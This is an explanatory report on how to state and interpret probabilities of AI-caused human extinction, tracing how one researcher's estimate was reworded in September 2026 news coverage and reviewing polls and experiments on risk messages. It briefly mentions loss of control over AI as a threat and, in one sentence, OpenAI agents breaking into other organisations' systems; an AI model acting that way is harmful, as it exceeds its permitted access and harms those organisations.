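People may have good reasons for these answers. Some care more about relieving suffering now, and others may doubt that spending more would reduce the risk by much. The answers also depend on how researchers word the question. In one survey, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's "very highest priority". In another, people ranked it sixth of eight issues, ahead of only transport and car crashes. The questions covered extinction from any cause, so people's views on AI alone might differ.

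### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

A disaster that kills 80 per cent of humanity leaves survivors who could rebuild. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 per cent and everyone dying. Anyone who chose the second difference judged extinction to be uniquely bad.

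| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The disaster makes people infertile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Any survivors' descendants eventually live in a near-perfect world | 77% | 67% |

With 8.2 billion people alive, the first step adds about 6.6 billion deaths and the second adds 1.6 billion. People who count only those now alive should therefore think the first step is worse, so the majority's answer to the basic question isn't a mistake.

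But the other versions suggest that many people hadn't considered the future when they first answered. They paid more attention to it when the victims were animals, presumably because they felt less for animals than for people, and when they were reminded of it. The reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, so the true effect could be smaller.

The main result held in Britain, in the United States and among Oxford students. Of the students, 37 per cent judged extinction to be uniquely bad without a prompt, and 77 per cent did so when told that survival would lead to a near-perfect world. The infertility result was weaker, because the difference in the American sample could have been due to chance.

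People who work on reducing existential risk consistently judged extinction to be uniquely bad. They can therefore agree with the public on every probability and still disagree about how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe with survivors.

### Ways of stating a small risk

Researchers have tested several ways of making small probabilities easier to understand. In 2001, Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to judge the safety of imaginary chemical plants with different chances of a serious accident. People could hardly tell very small chances apart without something to compare them with. The researchers concluded that people need fairly detailed comparisons with familiar dangers, such as car accidents, that have a range of probabilities.

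Comparisons can also push people towards a particular answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public's estimates of the chance of extinction fell enormously when people saw a list that included lightning deaths and answered in odds. A communicator who already has an estimate can reduce this problem by comparing it with both more and less likely events. But a comparison with the chance of dying in a car crash can only help people understand how likely an AI catastrophe is, not how many people it would kill.

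Another method is to state the risk over a longer period. The flood in the imaginary town has a 0.2 per cent chance each year, which is easy to dismiss, but about a 6 per cent chance over 30 years. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) suggests that this could persuade more people to buy flood insurance, but calls it an open question whether the effect lasts. It may fade because, after a few dry years, people may rely on their own experience instead of the number. Forecasts of AI catastrophe already tend to cover decades, so this method has less to add. Readers may also need the yearly figure to compare AI with other risks.

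Frequencies such as "100 in 10,000" can help if the second number stays the same, because people often look mainly at the first. In a 1997 study by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated a cause of death that killed 1,286 in 10,000 people as riskier than one that killed 24.14 in 100, though the second was nearly twice as deadly. Writing 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent as 10, 100 and 1,000 in 10,000 avoids this mistake. For extinction, though, it isn't obvious what to count 10,000 of, so a writer would have to ask readers to imagine 10,000 possible futures, which may confuse them more than a percentage would.

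Forecasters can also show people examples alongside a number. Imai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Oprea and Vieider in which people who already knew the odds of a gamble also saw sample outcomes. Their insensitivity to probability disappeared. A website could show hundreds of random draws for a 1 per cent risk, but a 0.1 per cent risk would need thousands. The experiment involved gambles, so someone would still have to test whether the method works for a disaster that can happen only once.

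### Words without numbers

Words for probabilities can mislead even experienced officials. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his most senior military advisers, to assess a plan for Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. As Friedman and colleagues recount, the chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30 per cent, but their report to Kennedy called it "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. He approved the invasion, which failed.

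A published scale can reduce such misunderstandings, but it doesn't remove them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10 per cent and "very likely" for those above 90 per cent. In 2014, David Budescu and colleagues reported tests of how people in 24 countries understood the IPCC's terms. Readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, so a very unlikely disaster would sound more likely than it should. Their interpretations improved across 17 languages when the numerical range appeared beside the words. The tests used ordinary statements about the climate, so they are good evidence for putting numbers beside words in general, but they don't show how people would read a forecast of extinction.

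Friedman and colleagues found that foreign policy analysts often confuse probability with confidence, which describes how good the evidence is. An analyst can, for example, be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. A 2017 American intelligence report on Russian election interference defined 14 terms for probability but used none of them in its key judgments, which gave levels of confidence instead. An AI forecaster with little confidence in an estimate of 5 per cent should state both the estimate and the level of confidence, or readers may take "low confidence" to mean a low risk.

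A verbal label for probability can be too broad to distinguish very small risks, even when it is given with a numerical range. The climate panel's term for the least likely outcomes, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1 per cent. That includes both 0.9 per cent and one in a million. If the outcome were human extinction, the first probability would mean about 74 million expected deaths and the second about 8,200.

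## Explaining AI catastrophe risk to the public

An estimate of the probability of extinction can change meaning several times as people repeat it. In September 2026, this happened in little more than a week to an estimate from Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic.

### The warning and its number

On 8 September, news spread that Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee, had resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that the rush to superintelligence was "gambling with our lives". Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reported Coxon's complaint that Anthropic was racing to build it first because the company believed it was the only responsible AI company. Coxon also claimed that the people building the technology earnestly believed it could kill everyone.

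Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote on X, and he put his estimate at ">10% within the next decade".

Hubinger's estimate is clearer than most statements of p(doom). The outcome is the death of all humans, the deadline is about September 2036, and the estimate is his own. But he gave no upper limit, so he could have meant 11 per cent or 60 per cent. He also didn't say how quickly he expected AI to improve or what he expected governments to do about it.

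The post is also compatible with Anthropic's own *Risk Report*, which had just rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. The report assessed the models the company had in July, while Hubinger included ten years of future models. Readers who saw only the two headlines couldn't have known this and might have thought they conflicted.

### How the number changed

The next day, Scribner (2026) wrote in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, on the news site Axios, that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade. Because that phrase could also describe a one-in-a-billion chance, it left out the part of Hubinger's claim that was alarming and that a sceptic could dispute.

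The same article included a chart from Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, in which "dangerous capabilities" ranked highest, at 21.5 per cent. The study counted $100 billion of losses as a catastrophe, but the article was about how AI could kill everyone, so readers could have mistaken this figure for the chance of extinction. It is twice Hubinger's minimum, for a period half as long.

On 10 September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that leading figures in the field, including Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, supported Hubinger's warning. Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This is a broader outcome than the one Hubinger warned about, because people could permanently lose control of AI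 and still be alive. Christiano was also vaguer about the timing and gave no probability.

In August, Hinton had told CNN that the chance was between 10 and 20 per cent. As Scribner notes, he added that anyone who offers such a probability "is really just making a wild guess". Support from eminent people shows that Hubinger's view isn't eccentric, but it is weaker evidence about the probability itself, because they have all been reading much the same arguments for years.

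On 16 September, Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger's post word for word in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, but a few lines later she restated its ten-year risk as a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". This roughly doubles the claim, because if the risk is the same every year, a 10 per cent chance by the end of 2030 is about 22 per cent over ten years.

Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei at 10 to 25 per cent. Scribner says the same range is Amodei's estimate for a "catastrophic outcome", which would not necessarily kill everyone.

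| Version | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September | AI kills all humans | within ten years | over 10% |
| Scribner, 9 September | AI kills off humanity | within ten years | "non-zero" |
| Christiano, reported by Chivers, 10 September | irreversible loss of control | "very near term" | "meaningful" |
| Shendruk, 16 September | AI destroys humanity | 2030 | over 10% |

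Shendruk's main objection was that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign" and that people believe it because of the forecaster's reputation, not because of data. She is right that nobody measured the 10 per cent, and her case draws on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that forecasters have no special evidence about extinction. But a hunch can still have a definite meaning. "By 2030" clearly misstates Hubinger's view, and it could not do so if his number meant nothing.

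She also points out that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. This point is weaker, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction.

### What the polls asked

Several organisations polled Americans within weeks of the warning. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll that the London firm Public First ran for Politico. Other results appear in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

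Two surveys from earlier in the year give some idea of opinion before the warning: YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) and The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 18 February–1 March | 2,177 US adult citizens | How concerned people are that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat |
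| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
| CBS News, published 18 September | Americans | Whether people worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most do |
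| Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September | Americans | How serious the risks of AI are | Very serious: 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | US adults | How concerned people are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

Some of these questions measure concern and others measure perceived likelihood, which can differ widely in the same person. YouGov has asked people how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". A respondent who puts the chance at one in a million could reasonably answer "very concerned", because the outcome would be so terrible, or "not at all concerned", because it almost certainly won't happen.

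In an earlier YouGov poll, about 70 per cent of people were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, but only 18 per cent thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, from any cause. So Quinnipiac's 73 per cent can't be read as the share of Americans who expect extinction, especially as its question was about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival. In the same poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own.

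Politico's question comes closer to likelihood, but its answer options were words, not percentages. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of just over 10 per cent might call the risk "moderate" or "significant", and so might someone who puts it at 1 per cent. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), a British question from 10 September, has the same problem because it offered a choice between a "realistic" and an "unrealistic" prospect. Reporters can also change the meaning of the results. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) was about Politico's poll, which had asked about the size of the risk, not about fear.

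### Who worries, and how much it matters to them

In the United States, concern about AI ending humanity has grown mostly among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

The size of the political gap depends on the question. In the September Economist/YouGov poll, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. In Politico's poll, 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 per cent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. Perhaps people take a position on regulation when asked how serious the risks are, but not when asked how likely they are.

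Survey questions about concern or perceived likelihood do not measure how much priority people give AI. In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25 per cent thought extinction likely but did not name AI, about 2 per cent did both. So roughly 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else. The figures are rounded, so there may be no real difference between the two groups.

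Voters can care about AI and still put rent and health care first, so "don't care" in The Argument's headline goes too far. A comment on the forum page *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* compares this with climate change, where over half of young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed but European green parties saw no great surge in support. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly.

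Questions that don't make people choose between priorities produce much higher figures. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a July 2023 poll in which 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents could agree without giving any other issue a lower priority.

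Support for particular policies varies in the same way. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent favoured pausing development and 31 per cent favoured continuing it. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Some people who choose a pause may prefer a slowdown but not have that option.

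### Whether the warning changed opinion

The September polls can't show whether Coxon's resignation changed public opinion about extinction, because they were all taken after it and none of their extinction questions has a matching result from just before it. In June, 27 per cent of registered voters thought extinction likely, and in September, 63 per cent of adults saw at least a moderate risk. These figures aren't comparable, because calling extinction likely is a much stronger claim than seeing a moderate risk of it, and the two polls covered different populations.

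Two other polls did repeat a question, and neither shows much movement. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that 39 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August. Chance alone could produce a gap of about four points between two polls of 1,000 people each. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the figure was 55 per cent in March.

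The warning may still have had an effect, since neither question was about extinction. A person could become much more worried about extinction while still finding AI useful at work.

Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to Coxon and Hubinger. On 12 September the New York Times reported on an essay in which Amodei asked the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Landymore notes that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it. Other news that month included OpenAI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. Someone polled on 14 September might have been reacting to any of this, or might have heard none of it.

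One figure in Lange's article is also easy to misuse. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, while the same percentage in the Quinnipiac poll were concerned about human survival. The match is a coincidence, but a writer could mistakenly cite one poll as confirmation of the other.

### Experiments on AI risk messages

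Experiments can show cause and effect better than polls because researchers randomly choose who sees which message. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) used this method in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* to test a common complaint, which Shendruk also makes, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now.

In three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, participants read news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

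This is strong evidence against the idea that one worry crowds out the other in a reader's mind, at least straight after reading. But part of Shendruk's complaint is that talk of extinction affects who gets to regulate AI and helps the companies that profit from today's harms. She points to a public database of more than 1,600 AI incidents that she thinks deserve the attention. An experiment on individual readers can't show how newspapers divide their limited space or how legislators divide their limited time.

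Greg Kestin and Nate Soares studied a longer message, a talk Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026 based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Kestin for another 35 and then took audience questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after.

The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming companies carried on "largely unimpeded". The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but people were choosing between bands such as 40–60 and 60–80 per cent, so the median could only stay where it was or jump by a whole band. The average rose by only about 6 points, and 61 per cent of people didn't change their answer.

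| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, perhaps because the arguments were new to them. But Kestin and Soares asked about earlier exposure only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might have underestimated how much they already knew. The fall among experts comes from two people.

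The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice, or of wanting to please a speaker who was still in the room. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. Their median before the talk was already ten times the 5 per cent that AI Impacts got from researchers in 2023, although AI Impacts didn't ask its respondents to assume that companies would go unimpeded. One of the study's two authors gave the talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, and their results are best treated as a description of the audience that evening.

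Neither experiment tested how to word a probability. The closest evidence comes from surveys that randomly varied their questions, such as the AI Impacts survey, where describing a more specific scenario doubled the median estimate. A direct test would be cheap. Researchers could show 1,000 people Hubinger's sentence as he wrote it, and show three other groups of 1,000 one version each of the same claim: with a range, with its assumptions stated, or in words without numbers. They could then ask everyone what outcome and date they thought the speaker meant, how much they trusted him and where they ranked AI among their priorities, and repeat the questions a month later. With groups of that size, the test would reliably detect differences of about six percentage points.

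### A number, a range or neither

The best argument for stating a number is that other people can check it. Readers could catch the mistake in "by 2030" because Hubinger had given a figure and a period. The phrase "meaningful risk" can't be misquoted in the same way, but it is too vague to check. Kennedy's experience with "a fair chance" suggests that people who receive a vague phrase supply a probability of their own.

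A number also makes an estimate sound authoritative, whether or not it is well supported. Hubinger's post gave no reasons for choosing 10 per cent rather than 3 or 30, and most readers won't know that.

A range shows uncertainty better than a single figure, as long as the writer explains what it covers. Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent reflects his own uncertainty, while the Forecasting Research Institute's 1 to 5 per cent for 2050 gives the typical expert's answer under two assumptions about progress. A range made from the estimates of the best-known people is much less useful, because it depends largely on whom the writer picks. Two people are enough to cover almost the whole scale. Scribner quotes Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, at 99.99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

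Leaving out the probability lets people who disagree about it sign the same statement. This suits a petition better than a news report, because news readers need to know how far the signatories disagree.

Forecasters also have to consider how their forecasts will be judged later. If everyone is still alive in September 2036, Hubinger won't have been proved wrong, since he gave survival a 90 per cent chance. Someone who now gives equal credence to his 10 per cent and a rival's 0.1 per cent should then lower their credence in his from 50 to about 47 per cent. But many people will probably just remember that he said AI would kill us all and it didn't. Those who believe the "by 2030" version will be able to judge him almost six years sooner, on a claim he never made.

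Honest warnings about unlikely catastrophes will usually look like false alarms. If forecasters warn of five independent events, each with a true probability of 10 per cent, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of them will happen. Forecasters can protect themselves a little by stating in advance which developments in the next year or two would raise or lower their estimates. The public can then judge them before the deadline, while there is still time to act.

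A company's warnings can also be suspected of being marketing, because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful. Shendruk calls it "a safe bet" that someone benefits from the hype. Most Americans don't seem to share this suspicion. In Politico's poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they are saying, and 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. But Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These results are compatible, because a person can think an executive is sincere and still not trust him to deal with the danger.

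Coxon's warning is harder to dismiss as marketing because he gave up his job to make it. His resignation is evidence that he meant the warning, but it isn't evidence that he was right. Hubinger kept his job, so a writer should mention his employer and put an estimate from people outside the company next to his.

On balance, the arguments favor giving the public a number, provided that it comes with a source, a date and some indication of how far others disagree. A percentage without that context is worse than a plain admission that nobody knows.

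### Drafting a statement

A writer who wants to report a probability of AI catastrophe can go through seven points. The middle column applies them to Hubinger's post.

| Point | Hubinger's post | What the writer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | All humans die | Keep it, and don't replace it with "doom" or "catastrophe" |
| Date | "Within the next decade" | Give the year, 2036 |
| Condition | None stated | Ask him, or tell readers that he didn't give one |
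| Source | "I personally think" | Give his name, job and employer, and call it a judgment |
| Range | Over 10%, no upper limit | Keep "over", and add estimates from a wider group |
| Comparison | None | Use a familiar event that is about as likely over the same period |
| What can be done | Nothing stated | Name a measure, and admit it if nobody knows how well it works |

The expert panel didn't forecast extinction or use a 2036 deadline, so the writer has to choose the panel's closest question and explain how it differs. For comparison, a house with a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year has just under a 10 per cent chance of flooding at least once in ten years.

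The bare claim was: "p(doom) is over 10 per cent." The rewritten statement is:

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill every human being by September 2036. This is his personal judgment, and he gave no upper limit and didn't say how fast he expects AI to improve or what he expects governments to do. In mid-2026, a panel of experts gave lower estimates, even though they were asked about a less extreme disaster and a later date. Their median estimate of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1 per cent if AI improves slowly and 5 per cent if it improves rapidly. A 10 per cent chance over ten years is about the same as the chance that a house with a 1 per cent yearly flood risk floods at least once in that time. Governments could require independent safety tests before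 companies release new models, but nobody knows how much this would reduce the risk.

Many people will see only the headline, so it should keep at least the outcome, the date and the source: "Anthropic researcher puts chance of AI killing everyone by 2036 at over 10 per cent; expert panel's estimates are lower."
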